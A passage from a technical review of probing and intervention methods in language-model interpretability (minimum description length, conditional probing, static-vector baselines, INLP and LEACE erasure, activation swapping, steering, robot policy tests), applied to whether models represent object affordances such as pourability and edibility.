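Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of how much effort a probe needs. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors for a list of objects, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is close to zero when the probe confidently predicts the correct label, and one bit when p is 1/2.

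Bob has no trained probe at the start, so the labels travel in blocks. Alice sends the first block without any compression. Both then train the same probe on it and use that probe to compress the second block, retrain on both blocks, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total, called the online code length, is

L = n₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where n₁ is the size of the first block and K is the number of possible labels. The sum runs over the labels in all later blocks, and each probability comes from a probe trained only on earlier blocks.

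This invented example has 400 objects and two possible labels. For simplicity, each probe gives the correct label the same probability throughout a block.

| Labels sent | Probability, static vectors | Bits | Probability, activations | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | – | 40.0 | – | 40.0 |
| 41–80 | 0.60 | 29.5 | 0.80 | 12.9 |
| 81–200 | 0.70 | 61.7 | 0.95 | 8.9 |
| 201–400 | 0.95 | 14.8 | 0.95 | 14.8 |
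| Total | | 146 | | 77 |

The two probes do equally well in the last block, so a test there would show no difference. Their code lengths differ because the probe on activations learned the labels from far fewer examples.

Voita and Titov also used a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights as well as the labels, so a complicated probe takes more bits to send than a simple one.

When Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's test on ELMo's input vectors, which do not depend on context, a large network scored higher on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The online code was 173 kilobits long for the real labels and 302 for the random ones. Accuracy was misleading for eight of the ten probe designs tested on these vectors, while the code was always shorter for the real labels.

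They also compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained input vectors but had random weights above them. Even random weights mix in neighbouring words, so an activation at "cup" could score higher than the static vector only because it contains information about a nearby "broken". One task was semantic role labelling, which is closer to affordances than part-of-speech tagging is. The probe scored 81.1% on the input vectors alone, 84.4% on the first layer of the random copy and 91.9% on the first layer of the trained model. The online code length fell from 381 kilobits on the input vectors to 365 on the random layer and 212 on the trained layer, so nearly all of the improvement on this measure came from training. With the variational code, the random layer accounted for more of the improvement (411, 306 and 228 kilobits).

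Code length still works when every object is new, because each new block contains labels that the probe has not yet seen. However, it does not show whether the probe has found an affordance or only a category. If the drivable objects in the data are exactly the vehicles, a simple rule that identifies vehicles produces a very short code.

### What the text already contains

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. Let T be a label, S the sentence and R the activations that the model computes from it. The mutual information I(T; R) is the number of bits by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about T. Processing can lose information but can't create it, so

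I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

BERT computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about a label than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, which is almost certain, someone could in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so they contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does.

The argument is even stronger for a label that is fixed for each noun. The word "cup" determines whether people usually drink from the object, and so does an arbitrary number assigned to the word, given a list of the answers for each noun. In this sense, the word's identity already contains the information, so a probe can't discover it.

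Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain about a property. They saw no difference in principle between a probe that learns the task and one that finds the answer in the activations. By their estimates, BERT's activations provided more information about parts of speech than static vectors in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations, BERT's activations provided more information in every language, but at most 12% more. They acknowledged that a simple probe may show how easy the information is to extract, and urged researchers to define ease of extraction more precisely.

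Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) replied in *Conditional probing* that probing should measure usable information, which depends on the kind of probe allowed, rather than the total amount of information. An encrypted document has as much information about its topic as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. Similarly, a language model may do useful work by putting information into a form that a simple probe can extract. By this standard, choosing a linear probe means hypothesizing that the information is in a form that a linear function can extract.

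They also changed how researchers compare activations with static vectors. The usual method scores each separately and subtracts. Conditional probing gives the probe both together:

gain = score(static vector and activation) − score(static vector alone)

Suppose that a test consists of 100 sentences, half about containers and half about tools, and that half of the objects in each group are broken. The label is "yes" only for the 25 intact containers. The static vector encodes only whether the object is a container, and the activation encodes only whether it is broken. A probe on either one alone does no better than answering "no" every time, which is right 75% of the time. The usual comparison subtracts one probe's score from the other's, so it gives zero and misses what the activation adds. A linear probe on both gets everything right, a gain of 25 points over the static vector alone.

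Hewitt and colleagues found this kind of effect in RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. Information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers because the part already available in the input vectors faded, while the part that came from context persisted into much deeper layers.

### Published probes rerun on static vectors

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how well word association alone could reproduce the results behind four published claims about what language models represent. He kept the kind of linear method each study had used but replaced the activations with static word vectors averaged over each name, sentence or story.

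The first two claims come from a 2024 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who used Llama-2's activations to predict where places are and when historical figures died. The third is about a direction in activations that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. The fourth is about emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, derived from stories whose writer was not allowed to name the emotion.

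The table reports R² for places and dates and AUC for pain and emotion. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Property | Measure | Static word vectors | Language models, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of a place | R² | 0.50–0.59 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Year of death | R² | 0.42–0.57 | 0.79–0.84 |
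| Pain against other states | AUC | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |
| One of twelve emotions | AUC | 0.84–0.88 | no comparable score |

The emotion test has no matching score because the original stories are not public. Barenholtz instead used stories that another researcher had generated with the same instructions. A method that used only the static vectors for the emotion words, and no stories, reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80. He also tested comments from Reddit. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym, which left other vocabulary associated with the emotions, lowered the AUC by only about one point, from 0.79–0.82 to 0.78–0.81.

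Averaging the static vectors of the words in a name gives two towns called Springfield the same vector. Barenholtz therefore tried vectors learned for individual Wikipedia articles. These entity vectors are also static, but each represents one particular place or person. The table compares them with two language models on the items that have an entity vector.

| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
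|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The entity vectors have about the same R² as Pythia on coordinates and come close to Llama-2 on dates, but their median error for places is twice Pythia's. R² is based on squared errors, so a few very large errors can lower it a lot, and two methods can have the same R² even if one is much closer on most items. Barenholtz points out that the comparison also favours the entity vectors. Each vector already identifies a specific place, whereas a language model has to infer the place from its name, and the vectors were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the test items.

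### Countries, centuries and held-out continents

To see what static vectors and activations share, Barenholtz fitted a linear map that predicts the activations from the static vectors, then subtracted the prediction. Subtracting it removed at most a third of the variation in the activations but most of the probe's success. For Llama-2, R² on coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the static vectors used. Removing the same amount of variation along random directions made almost no difference.

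That could mean only that both kinds of vector indicate which country a place is in. Barenholtz measured how well country alone predicts location by using a group-mean oracle, which is given each place's true country and predicts the average coordinates of that country's training places. It reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any language model. A high R² on this task is therefore possible without any information about where places lie within a country. The equivalent oracle for dates, which is given the century, scored 1.00, but this is less informative because the century is already an approximate date.

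Within countries, all the probes did poorly. The correlation between predicted and actual latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2, 0.20 for Pythia and 0.06 for GloVe. A new probe did better after Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear map could predict from the country. Its correlations within countries were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing the remaining static structure lowered these to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing random directions instead left them at 0.54 and 0.52. The static vectors therefore account for some of the ordering within countries, but most of it remains without them.

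He then held out whole groups, training on four continents and testing on the fifth. Every method did worse than predicting the average location; Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. This test is severe because when the Americas are held out, almost none of the training places have similar longitudes, and a linear probe may fail to extrapolate even if the activations contain a reasonable map. With whole periods held out, the language models did only slightly better than a constant guess, with an R² of 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, while every static method scored below zero.

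The language models also did better at separating pain from intense positive experiences. The static direction barely separated them (0.66 to 0.71), while the original study reported a clear separation in all 25 of its models. Barenholtz argues that accurate decoding on new items can't settle whether language models have internal models of the world, because fixed associations can also produce that accuracy. He does not conclude that they lack such models. He did not examine experiments that change a model's activations or behaviour, and the largest model he ran had only 7 billion parameters.

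None of his tests involved affordances, so applying his results to them is an inference. Averaged word vectors could plausibly do even better on affordances, since verbs often appear in the same sentence as the objects they go with, while few writers give a town's latitude. GloVe came within 0.02 of retrained BERT on pairs of objects and actions. A sentence that never mentions pouring may still contain "tea", "spout" and "full", just as a story about grief contains characteristic words. Categories such as vehicles, tools and foods would then help predict affordances in the way that countries help predict a town's location.

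### Edible plants and mushrooms

In an invented example, two probes for "edible" are tested on the same 200 objects: 60 prepared foods, all edible; 100 tools, pieces of furniture and vehicles, none edible; and 40 plants and mushrooms, half of them edible. The probes have the same overall accuracy, but one goes by category alone and labels every food, plant and mushroom edible, while the other has some information about particular objects.

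| Objects | Edible | Correct, category rule | Correct, object probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 prepared foods | 60 | 60 | 54 |
| 40 plants and mushrooms | 20 | 20 | 34 |
| 100 tools, furniture and vehicles | 0 | 100 | 92 |
| All 200 | 80 | 180 | 180 |

Both probes score 90%. A category rule, which uses only an object's category and how many of that category's members are edible, would also score 90%, so the overall score is not evidence that either probe detects differences within a category. Among the 40 plants and mushrooms, the category rule is right half the time, while the object probe is right on 34, or 85%. Random guessing would get between 14 and 26 right about 95% of the time, so 34 is well above what chance would explain.

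Earlier studies have narrowed the test in this way. Grand and colleagues compared animals only with other animals, and Sommerauer and Fokkens added sleds to their test of wheels.

Another check is to shuffle the labels within groups and train new probes on them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this check because its probes might have succeeded just by detecting where in a model's written reasoning an activation came from. The study shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. Probes trained on the true labels scored higher than those trained on the shuffled labels, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for another, so they had detected more than position. For "edible", a researcher would shuffle the labels within each category. A probe that had learned only the category rule would do just as well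 on the shuffled labels, while the object probe would lose its lead among the plants and mushrooms.

Some names, such as "death cap" and "deadly nightshade", also reveal that the object is poisonous, while "hemlock" and "chanterelle" do not. But people often write about hemlock as a poison, and a static vector will probably reflect that. Testing within a category removes category as a cue but not the association between a particular plant and the word "poison", so the static baseline has to be run on the same 40 objects.

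Holding out all mushrooms would be a harder test still. If the training objects were all prepared foods or manufactured things, a probe could simply learn to tell food from furniture, which would give it no basis for sorting mushrooms. The training data would need another category with both edible and inedible members, such as sea creatures. If a probe that learned from fish and shellfish sorted mushrooms correctly, it would have found something the two categories share. A failure would be less informative, as with the continents.

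Even a perfect score here would reflect only customary human use. Whether something is safe to eat also depends on who eats it and how it is prepared. Koalas eat eucalyptus leaves that would poison a person, and kidney beans are poisonous raw but safe after boiling. Sentence pairs can test the effect of preparation. "She boiled the kidney beans and left the carrots raw" and "She boiled the carrots and left the kidney beans raw" contain the same words, so their averaged static vectors are identical, but only the first describes beans that are safe to eat. A probe on the sentence's final activation can separate the two only if word order has affected that activation.

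### What a sound affordance probe would report

A researcher who claims to have decoded an affordance should first specify who is acting and under what conditions, for example "safe for an adult to eat raw". People should have judged the negative examples as well as the positive ones, and closely related items, such as two names for the same mushroom, should be kept together in either the training set or the test set. The researcher should then compare the probe's scores with several controls and baselines, all on the same test objects.

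| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Majority label and category oracle | how far common labels and categories go |
| Score within each mixed category | whether the probe distinguishes similar objects |
| Static vectors for the object and for the whole sentence | what word association supplies |
| Static vectors and activations together | what the activations add |
| The same network with random weights | what mixing in nearby words supplies without training |
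| Code length or results from smaller training sets | how easily the probe learns the labels |
| Random labels, if objects recur | how much the probe can memorise |

A report that makes a claim about situations should also include matched sentences in which the object stays the same but the correct answer changes. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention.

Each difference in accuracy needs a margin of error because each category contains few test objects. If a probe on activations sorts 34 of the 40 plants and mushrooms correctly and a probe on static vectors sorts 32, the language model's advantage is only two objects.

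## Testing whether models use the information

A probe for "can be poured into" may pass every control even though the model never uses the information the probe detects. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the model's activations or its input and check whether the output changes as predicted.

### Information that a model doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one set of models on only the roughly 70,000 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help the models choose an answer. They trained comparison models on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses, then trained probes to tell past from present in new sentences.

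The probes did about equally well on both sets of models. For one type of network, accuracy was 82.8% when tense had been constant in training and 82.9% when it had varied, while guessing would give 50%. Probes for whether the subject or object was singular or plural gave similar results.

Much of this information came from the GloVe vectors that the models started with. When the researchers started the same network from random word vectors, the probes reached only 63.1% and 63.8%, which is still above chance. Constant tense again made almost no difference.

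In a simpler experiment, the model had to decide whether two strings of the letters "a" and "b" began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" into half the strings at random. The "c" had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. It was harder to detect in smaller networks, which may have less room for irrelevant information.

The same problem arises with affordances. A language model's input vector for "cup" already reflects the word's association with "pour", so a probe may find that association in later layers even if those layers do nothing with it. A model that learns to predict all kinds of text does have some use for information about pouring, but researchers need to test whether it uses that information on a particular occasion, such as when it answers a question about a cup.

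### Erasing a direction

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether a person can pour tea into a cup, and records the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They do the same for jugs, hammers and kites. Then they repeat the questions, but change the activation at the object's name and let the remaining layers run as usual.

The change should affect answers about pouring but not answers to other questions, such as whether cups break when dropped. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) calls the first requirement completeness and the second selectivity.

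The simplest change is to erase the direction w that the probe found:

x′ = x − [(w · x) / (w · w)] w

In the earlier invented example of a probe, w was (1.5, −0.5), "cup" was (2, 1) and "hammer" was (0.5, 2). Erasing w turns "cup" into (0.5, 1.5) and "hammer" into (0.65, 1.95). The dot product of w with either vector is now 0, so the probe gives both objects the same probability, 0.27. If the model relies on this direction, its answers about pouring into cups and hammers should become more alike.

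A new probe could still tell the two vectors apart, because the hammer's entries are larger. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to deal with this. INLP trains a probe, erases its direction, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats until no probe does noticeably better than the majority baseline. In the two-entry example, a second round would reduce both vectors to zero, erasing anything else they encoded.

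Elazar and colleagues erased grammatical information from BERT's final layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer. But erasing that information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing information about the names of people and places lowered it to 83.1%, whereas erasing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 92.6%. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much erasure affected word prediction.

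In those tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, erasing information about where phrases begin lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. A model may therefore make slight use of information in one setting even if it doesn't use it in another.

### What else erasure removes

INLP can remove so much information that the property in question no longer matters. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments on BERT. For grammatical relations, INLP needed 779 projections, although each activation has only 768 numbers. Word-prediction accuracy was 94.1% without erasure, and the table shows the accuracy after erasure, in per cent.

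| Property erased | INLP | As many random directions | LEACE | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

In the first two rows, erasing random directions did more damage than INLP, so the drop after INLP is not evidence that BERT used the property. The original study found a clear gap for detailed parts of speech (12% after INLP and 56% after random erasure), but INLP needed fewer projections in that case. LEACE did more damage than random erasure in all three rows, but much less than INLP.

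*LEACE* (2023) avoids repeated projections by using a mathematical result. If two classes have the same average activation, no linear classifier can achieve a lower training loss than a constant guess. To erase a property, it is therefore enough to make the averages equal. For a yes-or-no property such as "can be poured into", the formula reduces to

x′ = x − d [dᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d]

Here d is the average activation for containers minus the average for other objects, μ is the average for all objects, and Σ is a table of how the activations' entries vary together. The fraction is a single number, so each activation moves only along d, and these shifts make the two groups' averages equal. Among all linear methods that do this, LEACE changes the activations least on average.

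*LEACE* also reports erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of larger models. The prediction loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. Another method that prevents linear decoding raised the loss to 3.24, because it did more damage to other information. The drop in performance is therefore a poor measure of how much a model relies on the erased property.

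More precise erasure can still remove correlated information. If most of the containers in a probe's training data are kitchen objects, the difference between the averages will also contain information about kitchens. After erasure, a model might give worse answers about pouring because it has lost that kitchen information. A fairer set of objects would include containers found outside kitchens, such as watering cans, and kitchen objects that aren't containers, such as rolling pins.

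To test whether INLP had removed other useful information along with the labels, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels again and retrained its output layer. For broad parts of speech, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 97.3%, so the missing labels could account for the loss of accuracy. For grammatical relations, it rose from 7.1% to only 73.8%, which means INLP had removed other useful information too.

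If erasure has no effect, the model may still use the property. Its later layers could recover the information from other tokens, or from a pattern that no linear probe detects. Erasure may also remove the property across all the data but not within each group, a distinction made in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026). For example, after erasure, containers and other objects may have the same average activation overall but still differ among kitchen objects.

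### Swapping activations between two inputs

An erased activation may be unlike any the model normally computes. Swapping partly avoids this problem by using values from a real input. The researcher asks the model about a hammer, saves the activation at "hammer", and uses it to change the activation at "cup" in the question about cups.

Replacing the whole activation would make the model treat the cup as a hammer in every respect. To test only the information about pouring, the researcher replaces the cup's position along one direction v, scaled to length 1:

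x_cup′ = x_cup + (v · x_hammer − v · x_cup) v

In the invented example, the swap along the probe's direction changes "cup" from (2, 1) to (0.35, 1.55) and lowers the probe's probability from 0.82 to 0.22, the same as for "hammer". If the model uses this direction, it should be less likely to say that a person can pour tea into a cup, but it should still say that cups break when dropped. The reverse swap should make it more likely to say that a person can pour tea into a hammer.

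Researchers often find the direction v without a probe. Distributed alignment search, for example, learns whichever direction produces the expected change in output when the activation along it is swapped with that from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a direction can produce this change even if the model does not normally use it.

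Their simplest example is a network that copies a number. For an input x, its three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The third unit carries the number to the output. The first unit also holds the number but has no effect, while the second could affect the output but is always 0 in normal use. Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher swaps in the value from an input of 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5, with 4 coming from the second unit and 1 from the third. The swap produces the output expected for an input of 5 by turning on the normally inactive second unit, so its success can wrongly suggest that the network stores its input along this direction.

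For pouring, such a direction could combine two components. The first would be a difference between cups and hammers that doesn't affect the later layers, and the second would be a pattern that neither object normally activates.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In one of their test sentences, Mary and John go to a shop, John gives some milk to someone, and the model has to complete the sentence with "Mary". They looked for a direction that encodes which of the two names came first, and swapped the activations' values along it between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table shows how much each swap reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one in the model's scores. At 100% the two names score equally on average, and above that the wrong name scores higher.

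| What was swapped | Inside one feed-forward layer | In the activation after that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

Inside the feed-forward layer, the learned direction had a large effect, although swapping everything in the layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that does not affect the layer's output. In the activation after the layer, the direction passed both checks, and earlier research had shown that information about name order passes through this point in the model.

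Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the second check can also reject a sound direction. In the copying network, the sound direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the swap from 1 to 5 then gives 1.8 instead of 5.

That figure depends on leaving the direction at its shortened length. The swapping formula requires a length of 1, and when the shortened direction is scaled back to that length, it gives 5. The dormant direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the check can't separate the two in this network either way. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in such a small example, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the directions.

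Wu and colleagues also considered the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the swap inside the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so one that shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. Wu and colleagues would treat a confirmed case as a discovery about the network's structure rather than an illusion.

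A dormant pathway doesn't show that the model uses the information when nobody intervenes, though it may well be interesting. Comparing the swap along one direction with a swap of the whole component is an easy way to detect the problem. If swapping the whole component has no effect but swapping along a direction inside it does, the claim that the model uses the information needs further evidence.

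### Adding a direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation:

x′ = x + αv

The number α sets how much of the direction is added. In the invented example, adding the probe's w to "hammer" with α = 1 gives (2, 1.5) and raises the probe's probability for "can be poured into" from 0.22 to 0.78. If the model uses this direction, it should become more likely to answer that people can pour tea into a hammer. Subtracting the direction from "cup" should make it less likely to answer that people can pour tea into a cup.

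Steering could succeed for several reasons. The direction might make words such as "pour" and "yes" more likely regardless of the question. A large α can also push the activation so far from its normal range that the output breaks down, as some outputs did when Lepori and colleagues steered small models towards impossible events. Asking questions whose correct answer is "no" would reveal a general bias towards "yes", and testing several values of α would show whether the effect appears while the text is still fluent.

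Khorasani and colleagues warn that a probe's boundary may also differ from the one the model uses. They compute a direction from the model's output by finding the change to the activation that most increases the score of one word relative to another. This works well for changing an answer, but it is circular as a test of whether the model uses the information, because a direction chosen to turn "yes" into "no" will usually do so whether or not it has anything to do with pouring.

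Failure is also ambiguous. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, analysed why some directions affect a model's output and others do not. They measured how much a small step along v raises the total probability of words associated with a concept:

change ≈ σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r) × Corr_p(r, Jv)

Here J converts a small change in the activation into changes in the scores of all possible next words, and p is the model's current probability for each word. The list r has a 1 for words associated with the concept and a 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σ_p and the correlation both weight each word by its probability.

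The first factor, capacity, is how strongly the step affects the output. The second, responsiveness, equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability of the concept's words before the step, so it is close to zero when q is close to 0 or 1. The third, alignment, is high if the step raises the scores of the concept's words and negative if it favours other words.

Suppose "She picked up the cup and" has only three continuations, "drank" (0.6), "left" (0.3) and "poured" (0.1), and the concept's only word is "poured". A step that raises the score of "poured" by one unit has a capacity of 0.3, a responsiveness of 0.3 and an alignment of 1. The product is 0.09, so a tenth of this step raises the probability of "poured" by about 0.009. A step that raises only the score of "drank" by one unit has more capacity (0.49) and the same responsiveness, but its alignment is −0.41. The product is −0.06,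 so "poured" becomes less likely.

Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts, including geographic locations and expressions of trust, on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make the concept less likely than it was before steering. The outputs were sensitive only to directions equivalent to about 1% of the activation's dimensions. As long as the text stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to words that were already in the top 2.5%.

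The best direction for a concept also changed with the context. In most of the models, the best directions for a concept in two different contexts had a cosine below 0.2. A direction taken from another context had at most 40% of the alignment of the best direction for the context being tested. A single direction for "can be poured into" may therefore fail in some sentences even if the model uses information about pouring in all of them.

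Shafran and Geva improved their probes by restricting them to the directions that most affect the output. The typical improvement in steering ranged from 17% for Llama to 118% for Gemma, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes had evidently relied partly on differences that predict the concept but hardly affect what the model writes.

These results suggest that a test of pouring works better with questions to which both "yes" and "no" are plausible answers. If a model gives "yes" almost no probability when asked whether a hammer can be used for pouring, steering may fail because that probability is hard to shift, even if the model uses the direction.

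### Inferences from categories to members

People often extend an affordance from a category to its members. Someone who learns that a new kind of jug can go in the oven will expect the same of a smaller jug of that kind. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) studied such inferences with invented properties, so that the models could not answer from memory. A typical question was whether robins are "daxable", given that birds are.

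The researchers used 4,032 pairs of nouns. In half of them, the second noun named a member of the first noun's category. The four models, which had 2 to 9 billion parameters, separated members from non-members with 79% to 90% accuracy. They were also more likely to answer "yes" when the two nouns were similar, even if the second was not a member.

Rodriguez and colleagues then used distributed alignment search to find the part of the activations responsible. They swapped this part between pairs of questions, some with opposite answers (such as one about birds and robins and one about birds and orchids) and some with the same answer. A successful swap makes the model answer as if its two nouns were related in the same way as those in the other question. A swap with no effect would still give the expected answer about half the time, because of the pairs with the same answer.

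The swaps worked best at the last token of the second noun, around layer 10 in Mistral and between layers 10 and 20 in the larger Gemma model. At the best locations, they produced the expected answer in 80% to 90% of cases. As a control, the researchers replaced "yes" and "no" with the irrelevant words "chart" and "view". The method learned this arbitrary mapping less well, so its freedom to choose a direction does not fully explain its success.

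They also tested the swaps on pairs in which similarity and category membership conflict. For example, a bee (0.92) is closer to birds than a penguin (0.82) is, according to a measure based on people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. With this measure, success fell from 80–85% to 63–67% on conflicting pairs. With a measure based on word senses in text, it fell only from 86–90% to 81–85%. Some of the drop probably reflects the models' own mistakes on such pairs.

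Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the models' activations entangle category membership with similarity. Their evidence is stronger than a probe result because changing the activations also changed the models' inferences. This entanglement could cause errors about affordances that have exceptions. For example, a model that extends "edible" from some mushrooms to everything that resembles them would include the death cap, which is poisonous. The experiment used invented properties with no physical basis, so it can't show whether a model uses an object's shape or material to infer what people can do with it.

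*Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model* comes closer to physical reasoning, though it concerns materials and not everyday objects. It examined whether a small Gemma model uses physical relationships, such as whether one quantity rises or falls with another. Interventions moved the probabilities of the model's answers in the intended direction in all 12 matched cases. The activations for different physical mechanisms also seemed to form meaningful groups, but a check showed that simple comparison of numbers explained this grouping equally well.

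### Robots and heavier cartons

A robot has to act on an object's properties, so its movements test more directly whether a model uses information about them. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) studied seven robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers build these by taking a model trained on images and text and training it further on recordings of robots.

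Xu first trained linear probes for twelve properties of 200 objects from one collection of recordings and 88 from another. GPT-4.1 supplied the labels. For properties that come in degrees, such as weight, each label indicated which of two objects had more of the property, and Xu tested whether the probe could predict this for objects left out of its training. GPT-4.1's weight labels matched measured weights for about 84% of pairs.

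Probes decoded all twelve properties above chance. From the activations at the object's name, they beat chance by 41 percentage points for category, 37 for material, 31 for sound, 30 for price and only 19 each for weight and fragility. Category and material have more than two possible labels, so chance is lower and the margin above it can be larger. Sound and price are fairer comparisons with weight and fragility, because the probes for all four chose between two objects, where chance is 50%. Accuracy was still 11 to 12 points higher for sound and price.

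Robot training did not strengthen this information overall. Decoding from the object's name was worse in the policies than in the models they were built from for 11 of the 12 properties, including drops of 10 points for fragility, 8 for weight and 7 for how easily the object deforms. Decoding from the camera image changed little on average, but it improved by 8 points for weight and 3 for fragility. Xu attributes the weak physical information to recordings that mostly show whether a task succeeded, which lets a policy learn one way of moving that works for many objects.

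Xu then made objects heavier in a simulator and ran six of the policies. In 13 tasks with closed containers, only the instruction indicated the change. For example, Xu described the milk as a "full carton of milk" and raised its weight from 31.7 to 308.9 grams. In 10 tasks with mugs and bowls, the instruction stayed the same, but the robot could see coffee or soup inside.

Every policy succeeded less often with the heavier objects, but weight was not always the cause. SmolVLA's success rate fell from 71% to 12% when the instruction described a full container, and nearly as far when Xu reworded the object's name without changing its weight. For every policy, adding the weight lowered the success rate by at most 8 percentage points more than calling the container "empty" did.

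People lift heavier objects later and more slowly, so Xu compared the ten movement commands that followed each grasp:

R = D_between / [½ (D_original + D_changed)]

D_between is the average difference between commands in the original condition and those in the changed one. The other two values are the average differences between repeated runs of a single condition. An R close to 1 means that the change affected the commands no more than rerunning the same task did. The table gives R for vertical movement.

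| Policy | Reworded, same weight | "Empty", same weight | "Full", heavier | Visibly full, heavier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| π0.5 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| π0-FAST | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.33 |
| SmolVLA | 1.40 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 0.98 |
| VLA-JEPA | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| OpenVLA | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.03 |

Most policies lifted the heavier objects the same way as the lighter ones. SmolVLA lifted more slowly after every change of wording, even when the instruction described the container as empty. π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA lifted faster when contents were visible, whereas people lift more slowly.

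These results are good evidence that the policies did not adapt their lifting to weight in this simulator, but not that they ignored information they had. Xu's probes tested for an object's typical weight, not for whether a particular carton was full, so the activations may never have reflected the change. The simulator had also given every object the same density during training, so little in training would have taught the policies that a full carton needs a different lift. Because Xu changed the inputs and not the activations, the experiment can't show where the connection between weight and movement is missing.

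### Interventions on affordances

None of the experiments described above directly changes a model's information about an affordance. Li, Nye and Andreas came closest when they edited activations to represent a second beaker as empty, which made the model less likely to continue with an instruction to drain it. But the edit targeted the beaker's state, and the model may have represented only that state, not whether the beaker could be drained.

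A direct test of pouring could use two sentences that contain the same words, "The jug has a lid on and the cup is open" and "The cup has a lid on and the jug is open". The researcher asks the model which object a person can pour tea into, then swaps the activations' components along a direction between the two sentences, at a token after both objects have appeared. If the model uses the direction, its answer for the first sentence should switch from the cup to the jug, while its answer about which object has a handle should stay the same.

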